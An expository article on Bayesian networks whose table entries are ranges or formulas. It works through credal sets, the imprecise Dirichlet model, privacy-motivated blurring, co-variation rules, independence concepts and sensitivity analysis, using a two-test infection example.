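# Parametric and imprecise Bayesian networks: reasoning when table entries are ranges or formulas

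## Bayesian networks and their uncertain table entries

A Bayesian network stores a probability distribution over many variables in small pieces. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are the variables, and a conditional probability table for each variable. An arrow from one variable to another makes the first a parent of the second. A variable's table has one row for each combination of its parents' values. Each row lists the probabilities of the variable's own values, and these probabilities sum to one.

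The standard theory assumes that every table entry is a known number, but often nobody knows these numbers exactly. Two extensions deal with this. A credal network, also known as an imprecise Bayesian network, has ranges as table entries. A parametric Bayesian network has formulas containing quantities whose values are not yet fixed.

The small pieces are enough to recover the whole distribution because of an independence assumption, the Markov condition: given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of every other variable that is not one of its descendants. For variables with finitely many values, as Mauá and Cozman (2020) explain in *Thirty years of credal networks*, the condition implies that the joint distribution is a product with one factor from each table:

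P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A joint distribution over ten yes-or-no variables has 1,023 free numbers, but the tables of a Bayesian network over the same variables have at most 80 if no variable has more than three parents.

### The two-test network

A very small invented example is enough to show both the method and the trouble with it. Variable D is whether a patient has an infection, and T1 and T2 are the results of two tests from the same kit. One arrow runs from D to T1 and another from D to T2, with none between the tests. The infection has probability 0.10. An infected patient tests positive with probability s = 0.8 and an uninfected patient with probability f = 0.1, and since both tests come from one kit, their tables are identical. Multiplying along the graph gives the joint distribution:

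| First test, second test | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| positive, positive | 0.064 | 0.009 |
| positive, negative | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| negative, positive | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| negative, negative | 0.004 | 0.729 |

For instance, the cell for an infected patient with a positive and then a negative result is 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016. The cell for an uninfected patient with the same results is 0.90 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081.

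The query is the event whose probability somebody wants, and the evidence is whatever they have observed. Let the query be "infected" and the evidence "first test positive, second negative". The answer is the probability of query and evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence:

P(infected | positive, negative) = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.081) = 0.016 / 0.097 = 0.165

The positive result alone would have raised the probability from 0.10 to about 0.47. The negative result then reverses most of that increase, but not all of it, because a negative is weaker evidence than a positive. A positive is eight times as likely with the infection as without it (0.8 against 0.1), while a negative is only four and a half times as likely without it as with it (0.9 against 0.2).

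The Markov condition makes the two test results independent once the patient's infection status is known. If the status is unknown, a positive first test raises the probability of a positive second test from 0.17 to about 0.43.

Salmani and Katoen (2023), in *Automatically Finding the Right Probabilities in Bayesian Networks*, use a network of the same shape for cows, with pregnancy in place of infection and a urine test and a blood test in place of the kit. 87 percent of the cows are pregnant, the urine test misses 36 percent of pregnancies, and the blood test misses 27 percent. A cow with two negative results still has a probability of about 0.45 of being pregnant.

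### When the numbers are in doubt

All of this took s and f as given. In practice, table entries come from data or experts, and neither source is reliably precise. *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks* (Laskey, 2013), a 1993 conference paper that went online two decades later, describes how experts' entries are typically revised. The expert states the local probabilities, and someone runs a set of test queries. If the results look wrong to the expert, the expert changes the entries or even the graph, and the process repeats until the expert is satisfied. Laskey writes that the first attempt rarely passes.

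Suppose the trials of the test kit were small and support only a range of [0.7, 0.9] for s and [0.05, 0.15] for f. The probability of infection stays fixed at 0.10. Each of the infinitely many pairs (s, f) in those ranges gives a complete, ordinary Bayesian network with its own answer to the query. The answer 0.165 comes from the network that uses the midpoints, s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, but the trials give no reason to prefer that network to the others.

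Midpoints can stand in for ranges if the exact entries hardly matter, which has to be checked for each network and query. Some experiments from 1996 suggested that the entries hardly matter. When all the entries of medical networks were varied at random, the probability of the true diagnosis, averaged over many diagnostic situations, held up well. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, a paper first presented in 2000, object to the averaging. Errors in the entries show up as variation from one case to the next, and the mean can barely change while the individual probabilities vary widely. This is a good objection, since a doctor acts on the probability for an individual patient. They also cite a 1999 study with real patient data that found high sensitivities, though this does not mean that every network is fragile.

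### Credal sets, lower and upper probability

Checking requires a way to talk about many distributions at once. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, all of which count as possible. Most authors take it to be closed and convex: it includes its own boundary, and any weighted average of two members is also a member. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. (In a set that is not closed there may be no smallest value, so the general definition uses the infimum and supremum.)

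For a yes-or-no variable, a closed convex credal set is an interval. In the two-test network, the "infected" row of a test's table has lower probability 0.7 and upper probability 0.9 for a positive result, and so 0.1 and 0.3 for a negative one. The lower probability of an event and the upper probability of its opposite always add up to one, here 0.7 + 0.3. The two lower probabilities add up to 0.8, which is less than one by 0.2, the width of the interval.

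A credal set does not assign weights to its members. Writing s ∈ [0.7, 0.9] is a weaker claim than saying that all values in that range are equally likely, because that would specify a uniform distribution over s and lead to a single answer.

The usual rule for conditioning a set of distributions on evidence is to discard any distribution that gives the evidence probability zero, apply Bayes' rule to each of the others, and take the smallest and largest results. The numerator and denominator must come from the same distribution, so dividing the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator is not a valid way to compute the lower probability.

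In *Credal Networks*, a set of tutorial slides, Cozman and Mauá (2020) treat an old puzzle as a small network whose answer depends heavily on one missing table entry. A king pardons each of three prisoners independently with probability 1/2, and exactly one of them will be executed. A guard who knows which one tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 will go free. If prisoner 3 is to be executed, the guard could only have named prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is to be executed, the guard could have named either of the others, and chose prisoner 2 with some probability d. By Bayes' rule, prisoner 1 then has a probability d / (1 + d) of being executed. The familiar answer, 1/3, assumes d = 1/2, which is not given in the story. If d can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is 1/2. If the pardon probabilities can also range from 19/40 to 21/40, the upper probability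 rises to 441/802, or about 0.55.

### "A serious possibility"

A puzzle can leave a number out on purpose. The standard example from practice is American National Intelligence Estimate 29-51, of March 1951, which concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board of National Estimates that had presided over the text, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days after it appeared what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's own figure was about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board. The lowest odds any of them had in mind were about 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20, though they had all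 agreed to the wording.

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied a few phrases to numbers. His first draft had eleven grades, but he dropped them because the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions. The version he kept has five grades between certainty and impossibility, and each covers a range of probabilities. "Probable", for example, means 75 percent, give or take about 12 percentage points.

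Mauá and Cozman open their review with this episode and write the Board's view as 0.2 ≤ P(attack) ≤ 0.8. They also represent the estimate's reasoning as a network of eight yes-or-no events. Tito's assassination or a coup could cause a change of regime, which affects whether the Soviets decide to invade, and that decision affects military build-up, propaganda and attack. The network's tables need eighteen numbers, and the people best placed to supply them had just differed by 60 percentage points on a single probability.

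Mauá and Cozman (2021) write in *30 Years of Credal Networks* that the experts could assert only the interval. In Kent's account, however, each member of the Board had a definite figure in mind, and the range from 0.2 to 0.8 measures their disagreement. In the two-test network, the range comes from a shortage of data. A credal set can represent either kind of range, and the calculations are the same, but a wide range calls for more trials if data are scarce and more discussion if the experts disagree.

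### Three questions about the same tables

People can ask several questions about a Bayesian network whose table entries are ranges instead of single numbers. Three research traditions developed around different questions, and for a long time they had little contact with each other.

For the two-test network, asking how far the answer can move means finding the lower and upper probability of infection, given one positive and one negative result, as s and f run over their ranges. Finding such bounds is the central problem for credal networks. Mauá and Cozman trace the earliest Bayesian network with sets in its tables to a 1990 paper by Lamata and Moral, a few years after Bayesian networks appeared. One motive was to avoid the labor of getting many exact probabilities from experts, and another was to test how robust a network's results were. A third motive, which Mauá and Cozman suspect was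 the strongest among researchers in artificial intelligence, was theoretical. The 1980s had produced several competing formalisms for uncertainty, and many of them turned out to be expressible through sets of probabilities.

Sensitivity analysis, a common practice in mathematical modeling, measures how much each entry affects the answer. If s matters a great deal and f hardly at all, the money for further trials should go to infected patients. For Bayesian networks, the obstacle was the amount of computation, because changing every entry step by step and recomputing the answer each time takes thousands of runs. Kjærulff and van der Gaag credit Laskey with the first attempt to reduce it. She computed the derivative of the answer with respect to an entry, which is the answer's rate of change under a very small adjustment. With a derivative, the expert doesn't have to state a plausible range,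 but the result is reliable only near the entry's current value. In 1996 Castillo and colleagues found the exact form of the function relating the answer to a single entry, which also holds for large changes, and by 1998 two groups had independently built methods on it.

Another problem is to find table entries that give a required answer. In the cow example from *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2021), two negative tests still leave a 0.45 probability of pregnancy. The farmer wants it at 0.2 or below and needs to know how good the replacement tests must be. People who build Bayesian networks met this problem early, and Laskey proposed using her derivatives to adjust the entries toward an expert's overall judgment. But many of the methods for solving it came from program verification, where researchers check by computer that a circuit or protocol behaves as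 it should. They use Markov chains, which are systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. In a parametric Markov chain, some of those probabilities are formulas in unknown parameters. For example, in *Parametric Probabilistic Transition Systems for System Design and Analysis*, Lanotte, Maggiolo-Schettini and Troina (2007) left probabilities open in a non-repudiation protocol and looked for the values that make it most likely to end fairly, with neither participant at an advantage.

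Methods from the 2000s could handle only a handful of parameters. By the time of the survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022), algorithms could handle models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

Parametric Bayesian networks are older than most of that work. Salmani and Katoen (2023), in *Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, credit them to a 1997 paper by Castillo and colleagues. The verification researchers developed their techniques "quite independently", as Salmani and Katoen wrote in 2021, when they connected the two lines of research by translating a parametric Bayesian network into a parametric Markov chain. The translation processes the variables one at a time, parents before children, and each state of the chain records only the values that the remaining tables depend on. In the two-test network, the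 chain first assigns the infection variable a value, then keeps that value until both tests have results.

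## Writing down uncertain entries as ranges or formulas

An analyst must state what is uncertain about the tables before computing how much an answer can change. There are several ways to do this, and they differ in which Bayesian networks they allow.

### Where the ranges come from

An expert can simply give an interval. Experts who can't may still be able to compare probabilities. Cozman and Mauá give an example with a three-valued variable whose values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The first value is at least as likely as the third, the second is at most twice as likely as the first, p₁ is at most 2/3, and p₃ lies between 1/6 and 1/3. Since the three probabilities also sum to one, the possible rows form a five-sided region with these corners:

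(2/3, 0, 1/3), (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (5/18, 5/9, 1/6), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

The expert gave no interval for the second value, but the corners show that its probability lies between 0 and 5/9. Recording only the three intervals would lose information. For example, the row (1/4, 5/12, 1/3) fits all three but makes the third value more likely than the first, which the expert ruled out.

If the entries come from data, the modeller can use the imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996. It starts from the ordinary Bayesian estimate of a probability. Suppose a value occurred n times in N observations. The Bayesian adds S imaginary observations, c of which show the value, and estimates its probability as (n + c)/(N + S). (The imaginary observations stand for a Dirichlet distribution, the usual prior for the probabilities in a row.) With little data the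 estimate depends heavily on c, which nobody observed. Walley's model therefore lets c take every value from 0 to S, and the estimate becomes a range:

n/(N + S) to (n + S)/(N + S)

The range has width S/(N + S), so it runs from 0 to 1 before any data arrive and narrows as data accumulate. Each row of a table has its own counts, so if a combination of parent values never occurs in the data, every entry in its row still ranges from 0 to 1.

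In *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard (2006) opens a lecture with Walley's own example, a closed bag of colored marbles. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With S = 2 imaginary observations, the probability of red on a future draw is between 1/8 and 3/8. A single prior that divides these observations equally among the colors would give 0.25 if the colors are "red" and "other", but about 0.21 if they are red, blue and green. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) gives this dependence on the grouping as a reason to use a set of priors. The range from 1/8 to 3/8 is the same for any grouping.

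The ranges in the two-test network could have come from this formula with S = 2. The range for s is 7/10 to 9/10 if 7 of 8 infected patients tested positive, and the range for f is 1/20 to 3/20 if 1 of 18 uninfected patients did. These ranges show how much the estimate depends on the prior. They do not account for sampling error and are not guaranteed to contain the true entries. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for 7 successes in 8 trials is wider, running from about 0.47 to nearly 1.

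The choice of S is also disputed. Walley suggested a fixed value between 1 and 2. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with failures that disable several components at once, finds that the model learns too fast from zero counts when S = 2. Engineers already have a rough idea of how rare each of these failures is, and if a failure never occurs in N observations, the model multiplies its prior probability by S/(N + S). With S = 2 and 30 observations, a prior probability of 5 percent drops to about 0.3 percent. The paper recommends a range for S as well. The objection matters for Bayesian networks because large tables often have rows with few observations and many zeros.

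### Blurring a table on purpose

A modeller may also widen entries that are already exact. Suppose a hospital has learned a Bayesian network from patient records and wants to share it without revealing whose records it used. An attacker with other data from the same population, such as a public registry, could attempt a tracing attack, also called a membership inference attack. The attacker uses those data to estimate a second network with the same graph, then compares the probability of a person's record under the two networks. If the record is much more probable under the hospital's network, the person was probably in the hospital's data.

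The usual defense is to add random noise to the entries before release. A user of the noisy network doesn't know how large the noise was, so they can't tell how wrong its answers are. Rocchi, Stella and de Campos (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks*, propose releasing a credal network whose ranges contain the learned entries. Its answers may be vague, but their bounds contain the answer the unreleased network would have given.

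The attacker now has to pick one network from the set. In the paper's version of the attack, the attacker picks the network that best fits their own data. The paper proves that, in the limit of large samples and at any given false-alarm rate, this attack identifies no more of the hospital's patients than an attack on the exact network would.

They also simulated attacks on random networks of 10 to 50 variables. Each simulated population had 5,000 people, a quarter of whom supplied the training data, and the ranges came from the imprecise Dirichlet model with S = 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Attacks on the credal network were never more successful than attacks on the exact one, and in most settings they were less successful. Raising S widened the ranges and gave more protection up to S = 100, but S = 1,000 added almost none. Rocchi and colleagues suggest S = 1 or S = 10 as a reasonable balance between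 privacy and usefulness, but the experiments measured only privacy.

The protection fails if the attacker learns S. For the range from 0.7 to 0.9 and S = 2, the width gives N + S = 2/0.2 = 10, and the lower end gives n = 7, so the attacker knows that 7 of 8 patients tested positive. Keeping S secret may not help much. With S = 1, the same range would imply 3.5 positive tests out of 4, so an attacker who assumes that S is a whole number can rule out S = 1.

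ε-contamination, another way to blur a row, is weaker still. It admits every row whose entries are all at least (1 − ε) times the original ones. Each entry's range then has width ε, and dividing its lower end by 1 − ε recovers the original entry, so Rocchi and colleagues left this method out of their experiments.

A follow-up, *Imprecise Probabilities for Privacy–Accuracy Trade-offs in Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2026), compares several ways to mask a network and to attack it. It also examines accuracy using naive Bayes models, in which every feature depends only on the class, much as both tests depend only on the infection. Masking made attacks substantially less successful and allowed finer control over the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

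### Corners or constraints

For a yes-or-no variable, the two ends of an interval describe the row completely. With three or more values, the modeller can either list the extreme points of the credal set or state linear constraints on the entries, as in the comparative judgements above. A set with finitely many extreme points can always be written either way, but De Bock (2017) points out in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* that algorithms for converting between the two forms can take exponential time.

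The list of corners can be long even when the constraints are simple. Suppose a variable has ten values and we know only that none has a probability above 0.2. Each corner of this set has five entries equal to 0.2 and five equal to zero, so there are 252 corners. With twenty values and a limit of 0.1, there are 184,756. De Bock adds that the conversion tends to be feasible in practice for the rows of a credal network, and for variables with three or four values it is easy.

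### Entries as polynomials

Salmani and Katoen define a parametric Bayesian network as one in which every table entry is a polynomial with rational coefficients in a finite list of parameters, each with a lower and an upper bound. An entry might be x₁, 2x₁² or x₁ + x₂, and a known number is a constant polynomial. A choice of parameter values is well-formed if it turns every row into a probability distribution. For example, the row (x, 2x, 1 − 3x) sums to one for every x, but values of x above 1/3 are not well-formed because they make the last entry negative.

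A formula can express more than a convex set of rows can. Suppose a single variable replaces the two tests and counts the positive results. For an infected patient, its row is

(two, one, none) = (s², 2s(1 − s), (1 − s)²)

which is (0.64, 0.32, 0.04) at s = 0.8. As s goes from 0.7 to 0.9, the row moves along a curve from (0.49, 0.42, 0.09) to (0.81, 0.18, 0.01). A convex credal set that contains both ends must also contain their average, (0.65, 0.30, 0.05). No value of s produces that row: s² = 0.65 requires s ≈ 0.806, and then the last entry is about 0.038.

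### Changing one entry and adjusting the rest

Many analyses change one entry at a time, and then the rest of the row has to change too, so that it still sums to one. With two values there is only one way to do this. With more, the modeller needs a co-variation rule. The usual rule is proportional: the other entries keep their ratios to one another. If the entry θᵢ starts at θᵢ⁰, every other entry of the row becomes

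θⱼ = θⱼ⁰ × (1 − θᵢ)/(1 − θᵢ⁰)

A different test can also give an unclear result. An infected patient tests positive with probability 0.80, unclear with 0.15 and negative with 0.05. If the first entry rises to 0.90, the other two must sum to 0.10 instead of 0.20, so the proportional rule halves both. A uniform rule would divide the 0.10 equally.

| Row | Positive | Unclear | Negative | Distance from original |
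|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Proportional | 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.81 |
| Uniform | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.22 |

In parametric form, the proportional row is (x, 0.75(1 − x), 0.25(1 − x)), with one parameter in all three entries.

*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) calls proportional co-variation the "gold-standard method" and credits it to Laskey. One argument for the method uses the distance in the last column, which Chan and Darwiche introduced. This distance is the logarithm of the largest ratio of new to old probability minus the logarithm of the smallest. *Sensitivity analysis beyond linearity* (2019) credits Chan and Darwiche with the proof that proportional co-variation gives the smallest possible distance when one entry changes. *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) extends the result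 to changes in all the rows of a table at once.

So the proportional rule disturbs the distribution least by this measure, and it's a sensible default when nobody knows why the entry would change. But if we know, for example, that the maker has improved the test so that two thirds of the unclear results become positive, the correct new row is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which in this case is also the row the uniform rule gives.

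The rule can also determine whether a change is possible. An order-preserving rule keeps the entries of a row in their original order of size. Under such a rule, "unclear" in the example could never exceed 0.5, because it would then be larger than "positive". *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) describes a case in which an entry must rise to about 0.6 to bring the probability of an event to a required level. The proportional and uniform rules both allow this, but under the order-preserving rule no permitted value achieves the required probability.

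### Rows that vary separately or together

A network is separately specified if choosing a distribution from one row's credal set doesn't restrict the choice for any other row. da Rocha and Cozman (2013), in *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, recommend separate specification as the default. It gives the largest set of tables that fits the stated ranges, so it adds no constraint that the modeller didn't state.

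In the two-test network, though, the modeller did state one, which is that both tests come from the same kit. If the rows vary separately, there are four free entries, s₁ and s₂ for infected patients and f₁ and f₂ for uninfected ones, and the possible networks fill a four-dimensional box with sixteen corners. With the shared parameters s and f, they fill a rectangle with four corners, the part of the box where s₁ = s₂ and f₁ = f₂.

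The box, but not the rectangle, includes a network with s₁ = 0.9 and s₂ = 0.7, where the first test in the kit catches far more infections than the second. This could be true of two different products, but for two copies of one test it is an artifact of the notation. The box's range for an answer is never narrower than the rectangle's and is often wider.

A parametric network can also describe uncertainty that the tests only partly share. If the tests come from different batches of the same kit, the entries could be s + d₁ and s + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ each lie between −0.02 and 0.02. Both tests then share the uncertainty about the kit, and each has a small uncertainty of its own. Older sensitivity analysis methods couldn't handle such a table. Salmani and Katoen list the restricted classes these methods accept, such as a single parameter in a single row, or several parameters in one table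 with each confined to its own row.

Rows can also be linked without sharing a parameter. Cozman and Mauá mention a comparative judgement of this kind. Suppose an effect has two possible causes. An expert may be unable to give any of the four probabilities in the table, but may be sure that the two causes together raise the probability of the effect by at least as much as their separate increases added up. In symbols, this is

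P(effect | both) + P(effect | neither) ≥ P(effect | first only) + P(effect | second only)

The inequality involves all four rows at once, so no set of separate ranges can express it. Cozman and Mauá note that networks with such constraints are not very common.

### What independence means for a set of distributions

A Bayesian network's graph states that certain variables are independent given others. Such independence has one meaning for a single distribution but several for a set of distributions.

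The simplest is complete independence, which requires every distribution in the set to satisfy the independences of the graph. The largest such set, the complete extension, consists of all the ordinary Bayesian networks formed by picking one distribution from each row's credal set. It suits a modeller who believes that a single correct network exists but doesn't know all of its numbers. De Cooman and Zaffalon call this belief the assumption of ideal precision in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, but they don't adopt it.

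The complete extension is usually not convex, and most authors prefer to work with its convex hull, the strong extension. In the two-test network with separate rows, each way of choosing one end from each of the four ranges and multiplying along the graph gives a joint distribution. There are sixteen of these, and the strong extension consists of all their weighted averages. The ends of the ranges are enough because every other product is a weighted average of the sixteen.

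The averages include distributions that do not factorize along the graph. Suppose s is 0.7 for both tests in one network and 0.9 for both in another, with f = 0.1 in each, and the two networks are averaged with equal weights. Among infected patients, each test is then positive with probability 0.8. If the tests were independent, both would be positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the average gives (0.49 + 0.81)/2 = 0.65. The probability is higher because a positive first test is evidence for the network with the better kit, which makes a second positive more likely. Only the extreme points of a strong extension are certain to factorize, although Rocchi and colleagues write that every distribution in it does. Strong independence therefore requires only the extreme points to satisfy the independences.

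The number of combinations grows very quickly. Da Rocha and Cozman describe a network with four three-valued variables, one of which has the other three as parents. Its tables have 30 rows. If each row's credal set has only three extreme points, there are 3³⁰ combinations, or about 206 trillion.

De Bock favors the complete extension because, unlike the strong extension, it has a clear meaning. Cozman (2013), in *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, gives a reason for taking the convex hull. A set and its convex hull have the same lower and upper expectations, and two people who agree on all of those would act alike, so it is odd to say their beliefs differ. For most purposes the choice makes no difference, since lower and upper probabilities are reached at extreme points, which the two extensions share.

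Epistemic irrelevance instead requires only that learning Y leaves the set of possible distributions for X unchanged. The individual distributions in the set may change. De Bock illustrates this with two coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. In one joint distribution, two heads and two tails each have probability 1/8, and the two mixed results have probability 3/8 each. The second coin then lands heads with probability 1/4 after a head and 3/4 after a tail, so the coins are dependent. The strong extension does not contain this distribution, but epistemic irrelevance allows it because both probabilities lie in the permitted range.

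The largest set that meets this weaker requirement, the epistemic extension, contains the strong extension and can give wider bounds. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) considers two yes-or-no variables, each with a probability of "no" between 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest probability that they have the same value is 1/2 with the strong extension and 5/11, or about 0.45, with the epistemic one. For the same ranges, Cozman lists four extreme points for the strong extension and those four plus two more for the epistemic one. One of the extra points, with probabilities 2/11, 3/11, 3/11 and 3/11, gives the lower bound of 5/11.

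De Bock defends epistemic irrelevance by arguing that if a credal set as a whole represents a person's beliefs, then a statement that one thing is irrelevant to another should be about the whole set. He also argues that modellers often assume exact independence for mathematical convenience, and that in such cases a requirement that tolerates mild dependence is more realistic.

In the two-test network, for example, some infected patients may carry so little of the virus that both tests tend to miss it. Epistemic irrelevance allows the second test to catch 90 percent of the infections that the first test caught, but only 70 percent of those it missed. In the complete extension, the second test has to catch the same share of both groups.

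Epistemic irrelevance is also directional, so Y can be irrelevant to X without X being irrelevant to Y. De Bock considers this an advantage. Most people would draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer and another from lung cancer to a test result, and would feel that reversing the arrows changes the meaning. The reversed chain implies the same independences in an ordinary Bayesian network, but can imply different ones under epistemic irrelevance.

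Cozman's arguments for strong independence are mainly practical. In the strong extension, every independence that can be read off an ordinary Bayesian network's graph still holds, provided that all combinations of values have positive probability. The set of distributions also stays manageable. For a chain of four yes-or-no variables with seven ranges, there are 128 ways to choose one end of each range, while Cozman reports more than six million extreme points when he requires epistemic independence, the two-way version of irrelevance.

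He also objects that nobody can revise one part of an epistemic extension on its own. In the earlier example of two variables with ranges from 0.4 to 0.5, an expert might now report that one of them, Y, has a probability of exactly 0.4. Since X and Y are supposed to be independent, it should be enough to change the probability of Y in each extreme point and leave the probabilities of X given Y alone. But in one of the revised distributions, observing X raises the probability of Y from 0.40 to about 0.45, even though Y's range is now the single number 0.4.

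Cozman concedes that strong independence lacks a direct justification, since its definition already assumes ordinary independence. He therefore proposes a stronger version of the Markov condition, stated in terms of epistemic independence, that implies strong independence.

The disagreement is partly about what the modeller doubts. If the graph is right and only the numbers are missing, the complete or strong extension is appropriate, and epistemic irrelevance adds dependences that the modeller doesn't believe exist. If the independences are only approximate, as they probably are for two tests on the same patient, the strong extension's bounds are too narrow. Most work on credal networks uses the strong extension anyway, largely because it can build on existing algorithms for Bayesian networks.

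## Varying one or two entries at a time

The simplest way to see how a modeller's ranges affect an answer is to change one table entry, leave the rest of the network alone, and recompute. This is called one-way sensitivity analysis. It takes little computation because the answer always depends on a single entry in the same simple way.

### The answer as a function of one entry

Call the entry x. The probability of any event in a Bayesian network is a sum of products, and each product contains exactly one entry from each table. Some products don't use x's row at all. Some contain x itself, once. The others contain a different entry from the same row, and under proportional co-variation that entry is a constant times 1 − x. No product contains x², so the sum is linear in x. This holds both for the probability of query and evidence together and for the probability of the evidence. The answer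 is their quotient, the sensitivity function:

P(query | evidence) = (αx + β) / (γx + δ)

The constants α, β, γ and δ depend on the other entries. The slope of the function is

(αδ − βγ) / (γx + δ)²

The numerator does not contain x and the denominator is positive, so the slope has the same sign everywhere. As x increases, the answer therefore always rises, always falls or stays constant, so its smallest and largest values over any range of x are at the two ends.

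In the two-test network, with one positive and one negative result, the function for s₂ (the probability that the second test detects an infection) is

P(infected | positive, negative) = (0.08 − 0.08s₂) / (0.161 − 0.08s₂)

It equals 0.229 at s₂ = 0.7 and 0.090 at s₂ = 0.9. The table gives the results for all four test entries, each varied alone while the others stay at 0.8 or 0.1.

| Entry | Range of the entry | Range of the answer | Width | Slope at the current value |
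|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.116 to 0.283 | 0.167 | −1.38 |
| s₂ | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.090 to 0.229 | 0.139 | −0.69 |
| s₁ | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.147 to 0.182 | 0.034 | 0.17 |
| f₂ | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.158 to 0.173 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

The false-positive rate of the first test matters most, followed by the detection rate of the second. The reason is easiest to see in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, and here the odds of infection are

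(0.1 / 0.9) × (s₁ / f₁) × (1 − s₂) / (1 − f₂)

The factors f₁ and 1 − s₂ are small, so an uncertainty of a few percentage points is large relative to them. Each triples over its range, while s₁ grows by less than a third and 1 − f₂ by about an eighth.

The ranking holds only for this evidence. If both tests are positive, the probability of infection is 0.877, and the formula contains f₂ and s₂ in place of 1 − f₂ and 1 − s₂. Varying f₂ then moves the probability between 0.826 and 0.934, the same range as varying f₁. So f₂, previously the least important entry, is now one of the two most important, and varying s₂ moves the probability by less than 0.03.

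### When the slope misleads

Multiplying each slope by the width of the entry's range gives a quick estimate of the effect. The estimate is 0.138 for both f₁ and s₂. This is almost exactly right for s₂ but too low for f₁, because the slope for f₁ steepens from −1.38 at the current value of 0.10 to −4.06 at 0.05.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2013; first presented in 2001) analyses a network for staging oesophageal cancer. One entry, set at 0.07, is the false-positive rate of an ultrasound scan for metastases in the neck. For one patient, the slope of the probability of stage III with respect to this entry has an absolute value of only 0.53, but it would be 4.74 if the entry were 0.02.

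A curved sensitivity function is part of a hyperbola, with a steep stretch, a flat stretch and a bend between them. Van der Gaag and Renooij locate the bend where the slope is 1 or −1. They advise a closer look at any entry whose slope is steeper than that or that lies close to the bend. In the ultrasound example the bend is at 0.05, so a small reduction in the entry reaches the steep part.

### Getting the constants cheaply

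An analyst can find the curve from the probabilities at the current value of x, without recomputing the answer at many other values. With s₂ = 0.8, the probability that a patient is infected and tests positive and then negative is 0.016. That probability contains 1 − s₂ = 0.2 as a factor, so for any other s₂ it is 0.016/0.2 × (1 − s₂), or 0.08(1 − s₂). Uninfected patients contribute 0.081 to the probability of the evidence whatever s₂ is. The probability of infection given the two results is therefore 0.08(1 − s₂) / (0.08(1 − s₂) + 0.081).

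Kjærulff and van der Gaag do this for every entry at once. They use a junction tree, a standard structure for calculating with Bayesian networks that groups the variables into overlapping clusters, so that every variable shares at least one cluster with all its parents. An inward pass collects information from the clusters into one of them, and an outward pass sends it back. Each cluster then holds the joint probabilities of its own variables and the evidence, so the constants γ and δ for an entry can be calculated from the numbers in a single cluster. Another outward pass, with the query added to the evidence, gives α and β.

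One inward and two outward passes therefore produce the sensitivity functions of a query for all entries. Earlier methods needed three full computations per entry. Kjærulff and van der Gaag used data from real patients to count the entries that could influence the answer in three medical networks. The averages were 738, 992 and 16,313, though they think the last figure is somewhat too high. Even for the lowest average, the earlier methods would need more than two thousand computations.

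For a single entry, the method can also compute the sensitivity functions of all the other variables' probabilities with one inward and two outward passes. These functions show how far an error in that entry spreads.

### The Chan–Darwiche bound

A sensitivity function applies to one query and one set of evidence. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, a paper first published in 2002, proved a bound that holds for every query, every set of evidence and every network. It is stated in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If one entry of a yes-or-no variable changes, the log-odds of the query cannot move further than the log-odds of the entry:

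|ln O′(query | evidence) − ln O(query | evidence)| ≤ |ln O′(x) − ln O(x)|

Here O is the odds before the change and O′ is the odds after it. So if the entry's odds change by some factor, the query's odds change by at most that factor, in either direction.

If s₂ falls from 0.8 to 0.7, its odds fall from 4 to 2.33, a factor of 1.71. The odds of infection are currently 0.198, so the new odds must lie between 0.198/1.71 and 0.198 × 1.71. The new probability of infection must therefore lie between 0.103 and 0.253, and its actual value is 0.229.

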